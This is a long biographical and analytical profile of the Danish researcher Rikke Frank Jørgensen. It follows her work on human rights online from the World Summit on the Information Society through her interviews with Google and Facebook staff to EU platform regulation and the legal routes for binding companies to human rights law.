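# Rikke Frank Jørgensen on human rights and the governance of platforms and AI

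## Early career and first work on human rights online, 1995–2014

Rikke Frank Jørgensen is a Danish researcher on technology and human rights, and a senior researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, the independent public body that monitors human rights in Denmark. Jørgensen worked on internet policy inside the Danish government in the 1990s and campaigned on it from outside in the 2000s. Later writings deal with the power of companies such as Google and Facebook, and with public authorities' use of algorithms and AI. Nearly all of this work concerns what protects people's rights when a company sets the rules, because people now speak, search and organise in online spaces that private companies own and run, while human rights law developed mainly as a defence against governments.

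### The legal starting point

International human rights law consists largely of treaties between states. If a European government bans a newspaper, the publisher can eventually take the case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the government. A user whose account is closed by a company cannot take the company to that court, because the company is not a party to the treaty.

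The treaties reach companies indirectly. Drake and Jørgensen sort a state's duties into three levels in their *Introduction* to a 2006 volume that Jørgensen edited. A state must respect rights by not interfering with them, protect them against third parties, and fulfil them by passing laws and spending money. The duty to protect is a positive obligation, so a state may have to legislate against what one private party does to another, or investigate it afterwards. How much a state must do about an internet company is far less clear, and Jørgensen has returned to that problem repeatedly.

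In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed a second approach, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs), which the political scientist John Ruggie had drafted. The UNGPs have three parts: a state duty to protect people from abuse by companies, a corporate responsibility to respect human rights, and access to remedy for people who suffer harm. The distinction between a state "duty" and a corporate "responsibility" is important. The UNGPs are soft law, and courts do not enforce them directly.

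Under the UNGPs, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm its activities cause or might cause, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked, and reporting on it. The work is ongoing because products and circumstances change. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a structured study that can form part of it. For instance, a social network that wanted to make users post under their legal names would identify who could be harmed, such as dissidents or people hiding from a violent partner, talk to them, and then change or drop the plan.

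### From the ministries to the campaign groups

Jørgensen came to law from computing. According to the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Curriculum Vitae* for Jørgensen, she received a master's degree in information science from Aarhus University in 1995, then worked for five years in Danish ministries, first the one for research and information technology and then the one for economics and business. In the first job, she worked on the government's earliest IT policy statements and action plans, among other things.

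In 2000 Jørgensen helped to found Digital Rights, a Danish campaign group. In 2001 Jørgensen received a European master's degree in human rights and took a post at the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The master's thesis, *Internet and Freedom of expression* (Jørgensen, 2001), already dealt with the subject of the later work. It examined how calls to control online content had led to both new laws and self-regulation by private parties, and asked in what sense the internet was a "public sphere". From 2004 to 2008 Jørgensen sat on the board of European Digital Rights, a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups. Jørgensen received a PhD from Roskilde University in 2012.

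Jørgensen joined the Danish government's expert group on tech giants in 2022 and the Danish Data Ethics Council in 2023. According to the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Management* page, Jørgensen became the institute's acting head of research at the end of December 2023.

### The World Summit and the 2006 volume

The United Nations held its World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Governments negotiated the texts, while companies, journalists and campaign groups lobbied them. Jørgensen was human rights adviser to the Danish delegation and also co-coordinated the Human Rights Caucus with the French researcher and activist Meryem Marzouki. The Caucus brought together more than sixty organisations that wanted existing human rights treaties to govern every issue the summit covered, from copyright to network security.

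They got little of this. Drake and Jørgensen describe the main result of the Geneva phase as "human rights damage control". Delegations spent hours debating whether a UN declaration could mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and agreed to include it only in the last days. Press groups lobbied successfully for a full reference to its article on free expression. Privacy received a minor mention. The summit's organisers had given participants badges containing radio tags without telling them about the tags or publishing a policy on the data. Governments did not set up the independent commission that the Caucus had proposed to monitor states' conduct.

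Some of the hardest arguments were among the campaigners. One alliance wanted a new human right, a "right to communicate", to counter concentrated media ownership. Human rights groups objected that a new and loosely worded right could weaken existing protection of free speech. They also argued that the existing right to free speech, read properly, already obliged states to secure diverse media and fair access to them. The objectors largely prevailed. Jørgensen's research also starts from their position that the task is to apply the rights people already have.

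The second phase turned to who should run the internet's core, which raised the problem of private power as a specific legal question. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private body under contract to the US government, managed the domain name system. In *Human Rights and Internet Governance*, a statement for the Caucus, Jørgensen (2005) warned against "a lawless zone escaping international human rights protection". That September, in *WSIS Civil Society Human Rights Caucus*, Jørgensen (2005) explained the reasoning to the full meeting. Human rights protection works because citizens can claim their rights from a government, and international bodies can hold the government to account if it fails them. No law obliged the managers of the domain name system to meet human rights standards, so this accountability was missing, and she argued that trust in one company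 and one government could not replace it.

The Caucus asked for a commitment to "specific means" of enforcing human rights in every form of internet governance, including governance by private bodies. When Drake and Jørgensen wrote, governments had tentatively agreed on a narrower text, which would require measures for network security and against cybercrime and spam to respect privacy and free expression. This would limit certain policies but would not make private bodies more accountable.

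The volume *Human Rights in the Global Information Society* came out of these negotiations. Its main argument is that nearly every question of technology policy involves a right that states have already accepted, but that policymakers and human rights experts seldom talk to each other. The first of its three parts covers the best-developed debates: Jørgensen on free expression, David Banisar on access to public information, Kay Raseroka on libraries, Robin Gross on copyright and Gus Hosein on privacy. In the second, Charley Lewis, Hans Klein and Marzouki cover association, political participation and fair procedure. The third contains Mandana Zarrehparvar on discrimination, Heike Jensen on women's rights, Birgitte Kofod Olsen on minorities, and Ran Greenstein and Anriette Esterhuysen on development.

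Two of the chapters deal directly with companies. Klein, using ICANN as a case, sees the solution as either attaching citizens' rights to private institutions or bringing the new private authorities under government. Marzouki finds that recent laws on cybercrime and terrorism had moved power from judges towards the police and private parties.

Jørgensen's own chapter, *The Right to Express Oneself and to Seek Information* (2006), is about internet service providers, the firms that connected people to the internet and hosted their pages. These firms had acquired what Jørgensen calls "statelike" power over public communication. In Europe the concern was notice and takedown, under which a provider that learns of illegal material must remove it or risk liability. A cautious provider will then delete lawful speech too, without review by a judge. Attempts to agree on a standard procedure had failed,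 partly because users, providers and copyright holders could not agree on what "apparently illegal" meant. Jørgensen argued that the state has a positive obligation to prevent commercial parties from restricting communication without a mandate from a court or a legislature. The chapter does not settle how far that obligation extends.

Jørgensen observed that lawmakers were basing their view of service providers on analogies from the physical world, an idea she developed in her next book. If a provider is like a broadcaster, it is responsible for everything it carries. If it is like a library, it has some duty to monitor its content. If it is like the keeper of a public space, it has hardly any such duty, because the speaker is responsible. The choice of analogy therefore did much to decide a provider's legal responsibility, often before anyone had argued for it.

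In *Technology and (Human) Rights*, a review of the volume, Stephen Petrina (2010) thought well of it and found it sober about what technology could do for the poor. But Petrina wanted more case studies and more theory, and complained that the contributors mostly took the "global information society" for granted and treated information technology as the force driving it. Petrina also found the links between technology and the right to development forced. Another reason for caution is that the contributors came from the Caucus or related advocacy and shared a commitment to human rights as the baseline, which is stated openly in the introduction. They argue for that baseline, and the volume includes little from anyone who doubted it.

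### *Framing the Net*

The dissertation partly met both of Petrina's wishes. In *Framing the Net*, Jørgensen (2011) started from the observation, made in meeting rooms, that people negotiating "the internet" had different things in mind. Some meant cables and addresses, while others meant a forum, a kind of television, or a community. In the Danish summary, Jørgensen assumes a connection between how people talk about the net and the political answers "that seem natural" (translated from the Danish). This draws on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who held that people understand one kind of thing in terms of another. A metaphor brings in the logic of the familiar thing along with the word, and people who act on that logic may end up building what it describes.

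Jørgensen drew four framings from the debates at the World Summit and its successor, the annual Internet Governance Forum. The book version, which Edward Elgar published in 2013, keeps all four.

Seen as infrastructure, the internet is a foundation everyone depends on, like roads. The policy questions are who manages domain names and addresses, and whether network operators must treat all traffic alike. The promise is a universal resource that discriminates against nobody. This frame is useful for questions of access but less so for speech, since it offers little to a user whose post a website has deleted.

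The public sphere framing starts from democratic life. Jørgensen breaks it down into access, freedoms and the resources to take part, so a village with an internet connection but no money, literacy or relevant content still has a rights problem. People expect their civil liberties to apply in a public square, but the online square usually has an owner. In the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *New book examines the pitfalls of the internet*, Jørgensen says that companies largely control both the online public sphere and the infrastructure underneath it.

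European lawmakers often pictured the internet in a third way, as a medium. This view makes it easy to apply the existing tools of broadcasting law, such as age limits and the blocking of harmful content, and gives priority to protecting children. It also has a liberating side, because anyone can now publish. But online, rules made for a few professional broadcasters apply to millions of private people, and it becomes easy to forget that blocking a page restricts someone's expression.

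In the culture framing, the internet is a set of practices, above all sharing and making things together. The central conflict is between copyright and a common stock of knowledge. This framing is more useful to people who are already online and confident there than to those who are not.

The framings overlap, and Jørgensen does not ask anyone to choose one, but mixing them without noticing causes trouble. In ScienceNordic's *Double standards for the internet hurt users*, Jørgensen gave the example of Western politicians who praise the internet as a democratic space abroad but vote at home for laws that restrict it. The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 made telecoms companies store records of their customers' communications for the police. Two American bills of 2011 would have let private businesses block or remove material on copyright grounds. Officials liked to call such arrangements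 "self-regulation". Jørgensen thought the term misleading because a self-regulating industry sets rules for its own conduct, whereas these companies were to police their users and carry out political decisions with little supervision.

Jørgensen tested the framings in two case studies of people who used the technology for social change. The case study on culture covered the German Wikipedia and the rules by which its volunteers work together. For the one on the public sphere, Jørgensen spent two weeks in September 2007 with the Women of Uganda Network and recorded 28 interviews, mostly with staff, members and partner organisations. The network combined the internet with older media to reach women in Kampala and the rural north. Jørgensen also met a group of farmers in the northern district of Apac, but spoke through an interpreter and got few detailed answers. The Ugandan study is therefore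 better evidence of how organisers saw the technology than of what it did for rural women. Jørgensen calls the findings illustrative, not representative.

There is a larger gap between the dissertation's subtitle, *How Discourse Shapes Law and Culture*, and its design, since neither case study is about lawmakers. Jørgensen assumes from the start that metaphors influence statutes and makes this plausible with examples, but a sceptic could answer that politicians pick whichever metaphor suits a decision they have already made. Jørgensen also concedes in a footnote that a fifth framing, "the Net as Business", might have appeared if the material had come from the World Economic Forum instead of UN meetings. Commercial issues do come up under the other four framings, but the fifth would have put advertising and the trade in personal data at the centre, and Jørgensen's research turned to these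 subjects after 2014.

The book reaches similar conclusions. The publisher's description, which Aarhus University's *New book* notice reproduces, identifies the role of private actors as one of the most crucial themes for human rights online. Jørgensen called for a review of existing internet regulation against human rights standards, a larger role for human rights institutions in internet policy, and closer attention to the technology industry. Robin Mansell of the London School of Economics called the book a successful and "very illuminating" analysis of a decade of debate. Because she was endorsing the book for its publisher, her praise is weaker evidence of quality than Petrina's independent review of the earlier volume.

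### The guide for internet users

While writing the dissertation, Jørgensen was also a member of the academic expert group of the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition in 2009 and 2010. The coalition, a network that grew out of the Internet Governance Forum, wrote a charter that applies the Universal Declaration, right by right, to the internet. The charter had no official standing. In 2012 the Council of Europe, the organisation of then 47 states behind the European Convention on Human Rights, appointed Jørgensen to a committee of experts on the rights of internet users, according to the Danish Institute for Human Rights' profile *Rikke Frank Jørgensen*. The committee drafted a guide that did gain some official standing when the Council's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 16 April 2014.

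The guide addresses the user as "you" and creates no new rights. It covers access and non-discrimination, expression, assembly and participation, privacy, education, the protection of children, and remedies. Users may use a pseudonym, though the authorities can sometimes have their identity revealed. Nobody should be disconnected from the internet against their will except by court decision or, as a last resort, for breach of contract.

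In the recommendation that accompanies the guide, the ministers declared that human rights prevail over the terms and conditions that any private company imposes on its users, and that states' obligations include overseeing companies. But the recommendation was addressed only to governments and does not bind them. The Convention on which it rests is binding, but only on states. For companies, the ministers asked governments to encourage dialogue and pointed to the UNGPs.

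Binding law could do more than the guide. Eight days earlier, on 8 April 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive as a disproportionate interference with privacy and data protection. The court could do so because a legislature had imposed the duty to store the data. No legislature had written a social network's own rules on what users may post, and the guide accepts this. It warns users that a network may restrict content under its own policies, and says the network should tell them so in advance so that they can decide whether to use the service.

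## What Google and Facebook staff meant by human rights, 2014–2019

The Council of Europe's guide left social networks free to write their own rules on what users may post. In her next project, Jørgensen asked people who wrote and enforced such rules what they took human rights to mean. The Danish Council for Independent Research funded the project from 2015 to 2017, according to the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *The commercialized public sphere*.

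Jørgensen's main finding in *What Platforms Mean When They Talk About Human Rights* (2017) is that Google and Facebook saw themselves as strongly committed to human rights, but looked for violations mainly among governments and paid less attention to their own business practices. In a companion article, *Framing Human Rights*, Jørgensen likened this outlook to the United States' "online freedom agenda", which celebrated the internet as a liberating force and treated human rights mainly as a defence against repressive states. Jørgensen's 2019 book chapter *Rights Talk* gives the fullest account of the interviews.

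### How the study worked

Jørgensen interviewed 13 people at Google and eight at Facebook in 2015 and 2016. Most worked on policy, and some were responsible for human rights, privacy or requests to remove content. Jørgensen also spoke to technical staff at Google and to people in community operations, the Facebook department that reviews users' reports. Jørgensen noted in *How platforms make sense of human rights* that two of the 21 had already left their company. Jørgensen supplemented the interviews with 20 public talks and testimonies, mostly by founders and senior staff, and the companies' terms of service and policies.

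Like *Framing the Net*, the analysis looks at framing, but it focuses on the meanings that people inside a company share. "Privacy" might mean collecting little data at one company and letting customers choose their settings at another. The prevailing meaning determines which events staff will recognise as privacy problems.

Jørgensen also drew on Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist who treated organisations as systems made of communication. Each system maintains a boundary with its surroundings and sorts incoming information with a simple code, such as legal or illegal for a court and profit or loss for a business. A complaint that doesn't fit an organisation's code may therefore get no answer, even if everyone who receives it means well.

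### Protecting users from governments

Every respondent named governments when Jørgensen asked about threats to human rights on their services. Respondents described states that blocked a service, demanded users' data or tried to control the platform. One Facebook employee said, "Censorship is against everything Facebook stands for." A Google employee said that "we mostly focus on minimizing harm from governments".

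When a government asked Google or Facebook to hand over a user's data or remove a post, trained staff checked whether the authority was genuine and whether the request had a legal basis and was proportionate. Both companies reported publicly on these requests.

If another user reported the same post, the company did not apply these human rights tests. A reviewer checked it against the company's community standards, which also banned many legal things, such as nudity and, on Facebook, pseudonyms. The companies handled far more cases this way. Facebook received more than a million reports a day in 2016, though a report did not necessarily lead to a removal. In 2015 Google reported removing 92 million YouTube videos for breaking its terms of service.

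Staff did not regard this content moderation as a human rights issue. One Facebook interviewee accepted that it would "impact the scope of expression" but denied that the company was deciding on freedom of expression: "We take decisions on a specific product." The same person said that "takedown is not really a user concern". But in *Negotiating boundaries*, a conference paper from the same study, Jørgensen cites a survey that gathered 161 user reports about removals on social media, 127 of them about Facebook. Users volunteered these reports, so the survey cannot show how common the grievance was.

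The companies also described their services as neutral. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said of its search algorithms in 2013, "We try very hard not to have biases." That same year, Richard Allan, who led Facebook's policy work in Europe, called Facebook a "neutral public space", though a privately managed one. Jørgensen objects that a service's design, ranking and rules steer what people do on it, and that the word "platform" makes this easy to overlook. If people thought of these services as infrastructure, they would expect governments to regulate them.

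The American lawyer Jeffrey Rosen had once described these companies as having more power over online speech than any king. In 2016 he was still happy to leave decisions about speech to their policy chiefs, because the alternatives were European governments or an international body in which China and Russia pressed for censorship. This is a fair reason to keep governments away from individual posts, but it does not explain why companies should not have to justify their decisions by human rights standards, as Jørgensen wanted them to.

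The Global Network Initiative (GNI), the companies' main joint body on human rights, also concentrated on governments because of its origins. Companies, campaign groups, investors and academics launched it in 2008, after Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information that led to a journalist's imprisonment and Google had launched a censored search engine in China. Google was a founding member, and Facebook joined in 2013.

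In *Human Rights and Private Actors in the Online Domain* (2018), Jørgensen reports criticism that the Global Network Initiative (GNI) had too few small or non-American members, did not assess its members independently enough and offered users no remedy. Jørgensen adds that the GNI's standards cover only how companies respond to governments, not how they enforce their own rules or profile users.

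In November 2015 Rebecca MacKinnon, a co-founder of the GNI, launched a broader check, the Ranking Digital Rights index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their policies and practices on free expression and privacy. Google scored 65% in the first ranking and Facebook 41%. By 2018 Facebook disclosed more about its human rights due diligence, had committed more strongly to regular HRIAs, and published some figures on the hate speech and fake accounts it removed. Google was committed to assessing human rights risks when it entered new markets, but the researchers found no evidence that it assessed the risks of enforcing its terms of service. Both companies were weak on remedies for users.

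Most of this supports Jørgensen, but the index measures disclosure, so a company can raise its score by publishing more without treating anyone better. Jørgensen also sat on the index's advisory board, according to re:publica's *Rikke Frank Joergensen*, so the index is not a fully independent check on the study. *Rights Talk* concludes that the companies applied the UNGPs only where a government interfered, which looks too sweeping given Facebook's progress.

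### Removing illegal content for governments

Staff also described their companies as law-abiding partners of governments. Jørgensen's example is the EU Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online, which the European Commission agreed with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in May 2016. In this soft-law code, the companies promised to review most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the content if necessary. The definition, from a 2008 EU decision, covered public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin.

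If someone in Denmark reported a post about a religious minority, for example, a reviewer first compared it with the company's own standards. If the post broke them, the company removed it without anyone having to decide whether it was illegal in Denmark. The reviewer turned to national law only "where necessary", presumably when the company's standards did not settle the matter. No court took part in this process. EUbusiness (2020) described the same order of steps four years later.

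Jørgensen objects that European governments had approved a process in which private companies applied private rules without the safeguards of a court. This was co-regulation, in which public authorities hand companies part of the job of enforcing norms. In Luhmann's terms, a question about legality had passed to organisations that decide by profit and loss. The companies gave up very little, since the code largely described what they already did, and they gained official approval for it. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy, said in 2016 that on hate speech "there's not one single source that provides us with an answer", and that Facebook had to consider what was best for the people in its community.

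Allan had defended this approach in 2013, when he called it unrealistic to expect a judicial process, or the police, in every dispute. With a million reports a day, he had a point, and people under attack need posts to come down quickly. But this only justifies letting the company act first. A user could still get an independent decision afterwards, and the volume of reports doesn't require a company's rules to come before the law.

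The code gained more legal weight in January 2025, when the EU integrated a revised version into its Digital Services Act. Twelve services signed it, including TikTok and X. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes the integration of the revised Code of conduct* (2025), the largest platforms can use the code to show they are reducing the spread of illegal content, and independent auditors check each year whether they keep to it. But joining the code does not in itself create a presumption that a company complies with the Act (Inside Global Tech, 2025).

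Under the new commitments summarised in *Revised code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (Lacourt, 2025), hate speech now means whatever national law defines as hate speech. Non-profit or public bodies with relevant expertise monitor how the companies handle notices. The companies promise to do their best to review most notices within 24 hours, and Euronews (2025) gave the target as at least two-thirds. None of these commitments involves a court in deciding on the notices.

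The Commission also encouraged the companies to report how far their recommendation systems spread illegal posts before removal, according to the European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025). This would give outsiders information about the companies' part in the problem. The first monitoring results, published in April 2026, combined data from the outside monitors with the companies' self-assessments, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). Outside scrutiny addresses part of Jørgensen's criticism, though company staff still decide what to remove.

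### Privacy as control over sharing

Jørgensen was struck by how much the interviewees emphasised privacy. Both companies had built extensive internal checks, partly because of European court cases, and neither released a new product without privacy clearance. At Google, each project's technical lead had to document how the project would collect, use, share and delete information.

Staff understood privacy narrowly, as users' ability to foresee and control what they shared with other users. "Putting people in control is an art," a Facebook employee said, comparing it to the dashboard of a car. Interviewees pointed to tools such as Facebook's Privacy Checkup and Google's Incognito Mode. No interviewee connected privacy with limits on what the company itself collected, although European data protection law does.

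A Facebook user could hide every post from everyone else, but Facebook would still collect data on what that user did. Users could turn off personalised advertisements but could not opt out of the advertising model without leaving. Staff stressed that anyone could leave and take their data with them. Jørgensen replies that leaving is hard because people have built relationships on these services over years and can hardly recreate them elsewhere.

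The companies defended their model by arguing that advertising kept the services free, so poor people got the same product as rich ones, and that more data made the product better. A Google interviewee found much of the privacy debate paternalistic, because "people share what they want to share". Allan argued in 2014 that Facebook's power over a user is fundamentally different from a government's power over a citizen.

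He was right, since Facebook cannot arrest anyone. But a government can demand only the data that a company has kept. If Facebook and Google collected less, they would also have less data to protect from the governments their staff worried about.

In the 2018 chapter, Jørgensen explains why voluntary commitments are especially weak on privacy. A company can be expected to resist an improper government request, but it is unlikely to be critical of data collection that its income depends on. Free expression conflicts less directly with the business model, and companies also remove lawful speech for other reasons, such as unclear liability rules and government pressure.

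### The complaints against both companies

In their 2017 study *Right to Privacy Meets Online Platforms*, Jørgensen and Desai examined 13 complaints against Google and Facebook from 2011 to 2016, along with a research report. The cases included an American complaint about Google Buzz, a social network built on Google's email service; a lawsuit against Facebook by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems; and the Spanish case that gave Europeans a "right to be forgotten" in search results. Jørgensen and Desai compared American and European privacy law, identified the concerns the complaints shared, and then asked how well each legal system addressed them.

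In both regions, there were concerns that users did not know what the companies did with their data or had not properly consented to it. American law treated users mainly as consumers, while European law gave them specific data protection rights. But both systems assumed that people with enough information could decide not to use a service. Jørgensen and Desai argue that neither system offered much protection against the imbalance of power between users and companies, or questioned a business model that rewards collecting as much data as possible.

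The assumption also does not hold for people who never signed up. The French regulator had criticised Google for collecting data on "passive" users, who only visited other companies' websites where Google sold advertising space.

Thirteen disputes cannot show how often such problems occurred, and all of them predate May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply. ITPro's *Schrems strikes again, filing GDPR complaints against Facebook and Google* reported that, within days of that change, Schrems filed complaints against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp over "forced consent". The regulation requires that users give consent freely, and Schrems argued that companies could not make it a condition of using a service.

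In January 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, €390 million over Facebook and Instagram. The regulator rejected Meta's argument that its contract with users gave it a sufficient legal basis for personalised advertising. European law could therefore reach the business model more directly than Jørgensen and Desai had expected, but doing so took over four years.

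### What the interviews can show

The interview study has serious limits. Google and Facebook had tens of thousands of employees between them, and Jørgensen reached 21 people through personal contacts and persistence. Staff kept referring Jørgensen to a single contact. The companies did not allow recordings, so readers cannot check the anonymous quotations. They also treated internal procedures as confidential, including how difficult removal decisions moved up the hierarchy. Jørgensen concedes that the interviews revealed little beyond the official policies.

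The choice of interviewees may also have influenced the main finding, since employees whose job is to deal with governments will naturally talk about them. But the sample included people from the department that handled users' reports. Jørgensen also confronted interviewees with scholars' and activists' criticisms, especially on privacy, so they could discuss the companies' own conduct.

Luhmann's theory is less helpful here. It gives Jørgensen a good vocabulary for the results, but one could describe almost any corporate attitude as defending a boundary.

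The conclusion about the companies' official position is well supported. Staff in different jobs gave the same account in private as executives gave on stage, which is evidence of a shared frame. The study reveals much less about what employees privately believed or argued about among themselves. Interviewees described internal debate as blunt, but mostly about technical solutions.

It also cannot show by itself that the companies harmed people's rights. The published rules, the removal figures and the complaints are better evidence for this. Two American companies in 2015 and 2016 do not represent the whole industry either.

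### Changes since the interviews

In 2018 it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had to testify before Congress. Jørgensen considered this a significant change because the hearings dealt with Facebook's own business practices.

Facebook then accepted more outside review. In 2020 auditors published an assessment of its civil rights record. DataEthics noted that Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, had warned that Facebook would not adopt every recommendation. That year an Oversight Board also began hearing appeals against decisions on Facebook and Instagram posts. The company must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations. In March 2021 Facebook published a corporate human rights policy based on the UNGPs.

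So Meta came to treat content moderation officially as a human rights issue, which none of Jørgensen's interviewees had done. It is unclear how much this restrains the company. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The Oversight Board later criticised Meta for making these changes hastily and for not saying publicly what human rights due diligence, if any, it had done beforehand.

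Amnesty International also criticised the business model, concluding in 2019 that it was "inherently incompatible with the right to privacy", according to The Living Library's *Surveillance giants*. *Tech Giants and Human Rights* (Methven O'Brien, Jørgensen and Hogan, 2021) addressed the companies' investors and was partly funded by the ethics council of the Swedish national pension funds.

The most recent outside reviews come from the EU, where the largest platforms must now by law publish yearly assessments of the risks their services create, including risks to free expression, and outside auditors examine their safeguards. Jørgensen had found this kind of attention to the companies' own conduct missing in 2015. Scott and Jahangir (2026) built an AI search tool to help people use these documents, which they describe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*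 as long, legalistic and often hard to understand.

Users have also gained ways to contest decisions. Meta has promised the Commission easier ways to report illegal content and complain about moderation on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users can also take their case to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases and criticised "striking and constantly recurring problems" (Glismann, 2026, *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, translated from the German). The figure covers only disputes that users brought, so it does not show how often platforms get decisions wrong overall.

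## How human rights law could reach platforms, 2019–2026

Before the EU required the largest platforms to assess their own risks, lawyers disagreed about whether and how human rights law could impose obligations on companies. In January 2017, Jørgensen brought lawyers and media scholars to the Danish Institute for Human Rights to discuss the question. Their papers became *Human Rights in the Age of Platforms* (Jørgensen, 2019).

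### The 2019 book

The first of the book's three parts is about datafication, turning people's behaviour into data that companies can analyse and use. Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies which profit from predicting behaviour end up trying to steer it. Mikkel Flyverbom and Glen Whelan describe how platforms shape what their users know of the world, and Anja Bechmann warns that machine learning can discriminate systematically if nobody builds human rights norms into it. Google and Facebook staff had described privacy to Jørgensen as control over what one shares. Jens-Erik Mai rejects this idea, arguing that such control is not enough when so much depends on what companies later construct from the information.

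The second part covers the platforms' own practices. Fernando Bermejo traces the history of online advertising. Jillian York and Ethan Zuckerman distinguish hard control over what people may publish from soft control over what others are likely to see. Jørgensen's chapter reports the interviews. The third part is about regulation, and its contributors disagree most about who owes duties to whom.

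Jørgensen's introduction places the companies "in a gray zone between human rights law and corporate social responsibility". No authority has settled what their responsibility requires.

The UN Human Rights Council has repeatedly affirmed since 2012 that people have the same rights online as offline. Jørgensen considers this incomplete, because people's rights in privately owned online spaces depend on whether a state has written them into laws that bind companies, or on whether the companies choose to respect them. By 2018, for example, EU law let European users enforce data protection rights against Facebook, but they had no comparable law to invoke when Facebook deleted a lawful post.

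Horowitz's Finnish review, *Oikeuksien ongelmat alustojen aikakaudella*, praised the book as a textbook but found that several chapters never explain what human rights mean for the problem they discuss. Horowitz also thought the book mainly concerned people in the global North, although about 40% of the world was still offline and Facebook's dominance had helped hate speech spread in Myanmar and Sri Lanka. The book covers problems more than solutions, which Jørgensen told an interviewer was deliberate. Some of its authors do propose solutions, based on different views of the law.

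### Four legal routes

The first route is for platforms to respect human rights voluntarily under the UNGPs. Its weakness showed when Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct in 2025. A user who thought this broke the company's own human rights policy could not sue on that ground.

States' positive obligations offer a second route. In *I v Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at the public hospital where she worked had read her patient records. The hospital had no full log of who had opened them, so she could not prove it and lost in the Finnish courts. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for her because Finland had not secured the records against unauthorised access, and it did not require her to show that anyone had leaked them.

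That hospital was public, so *K.U. v Finland*, decided later the same year, is closer to the problem of platforms. Someone had placed an online dating advertisement in the name of a twelve-year-old boy, and Finnish law did not let the police make the internet provider identify that person. The Court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy. In both cases the judgment bound only the state and came years after the harm.

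The third route is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, parts of which people can invoke directly against a private party. In the *Bauer* case (2018), two German widows claimed payment for leave their late husbands had not taken. German law treated the leave as lost. One husband had worked for a private employer, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the Charter's right to paid leave bound that employer directly.

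The Court has also given the Charter's ban on discrimination this effect, and the legal scholar Eleni Frantziou argues that most of the Charter qualifies, including data protection. Free expression is a harder case than an employer's duty to provide paid leave, because a court would have to weigh a user's wish to post something against the platform's freedom to run its business and the rights of other users.

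Legislation is the fourth route. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turns the right to data protection into specific duties, such as collecting no more data than a stated purpose requires, and applies them to companies and most public bodies. Users know in advance what a company must do for them, and a regulator can act before a victim sues. But this route works only if a legislature passes the law and the regulator enforces it.

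Jørgensen relies mainly on this fourth route. *Tech-giganter og menneskerettigheder* ("Tech giants and human rights") is her essay for a Danish study of power that grew out of workshops in 2024. In it, she states that human rights law does not directly bind companies and that supervision and enforcement will be decisive for protecting citizens. The UNGPs still matter on this view, because legislators can make their voluntary duties, such as assessing risks to rights, compulsory.

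### Callamard and Land on companies' own duties

Agnès Callamard, then a UN special rapporteur and later head of Amnesty International, argues in the 2019 book that companies have human rights obligations of their own, which binding international law should ideally set out. Callamard finds support in the drafting of Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty provision on free expression. Delegates rejected wording that would have protected expression only against "governmental action", because private monopolies could obstruct information just as badly. Under the final text, exercising the right carries "special duties and responsibilities".

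This is weaker support than Callamard needs. As Callamard acknowledges, the drafters did not give private actors the same obligations as states, and the "special duties" fall on those who exercise free expression. Callamard makes a stronger, practical argument that companies should have duties that fit their capacity to decide what to take down, whose account to close and whose anonymity to lift, on a scale that most states cannot match.

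Callamard doubts, however, that this is the time to negotiate a treaty, because nationalist governments are in power, protection for free expression is declining, and a new text would probably weaken people's rights. Callamard's fallback is self-regulation with outside checks, modelled on the 2010 code for private security companies. The code's Geneva-based association has governments, industry and civil society on its board, certifies members and handles complaints. In practice, Callamard and Jørgensen differ more over what to do without a treaty than over treaties themselves. Jørgensen would turn to legislation, which the EU has since shown to be achievable.

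Molly Land, a human rights lawyer, argues in the same book that much censorship that appears private is the work of states. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what a private party does on the state's instructions or when using governmental powers granted by law.

From 2017, a German law threatened platforms with heavy fines unless they removed illegal posts after a complaint. Platforms then had to judge what the law forbade, which is normally a court's job. Land would treat a deletion under such a law as an act of the state, which must meet human rights standards, but would not do so if the state had only applied informal pressure. Nor would Land treat a deletion as an act of the state if a British police unit had reported the post as a breach of the platform's own rules, although Britain would have to justify the report.

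Land accepts only limited direct duties for platforms when their decisions are truly private. Every platform should explain its rules, hear complaints and remedy harm. Only platforms so dominant that users cannot easily find an audience elsewhere would also have to justify their moderation under Article 19. Land would leave further regulation to legislation, including competition law to give users alternatives.

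Land admits that it is controversial to treat removal after a complaint as state action. Doing so would have large consequences, because EU law still includes notice and takedown, which Jørgensen criticised in 2006.

Jørgensen and Zuleta (2020) extended Jørgensen's criticism of the hate speech code to a broad range of EU policies, which they believed encouraged and legitimised private control of expression. They examined how Facebook balanced different rights and suggested ways forward based on recommendations from the UN human rights system. In the best-known UN proposal, David Kaye, the UN's expert on free expression, urged companies in 2018 to base their content rules on human rights law instead of national laws or their own interests.

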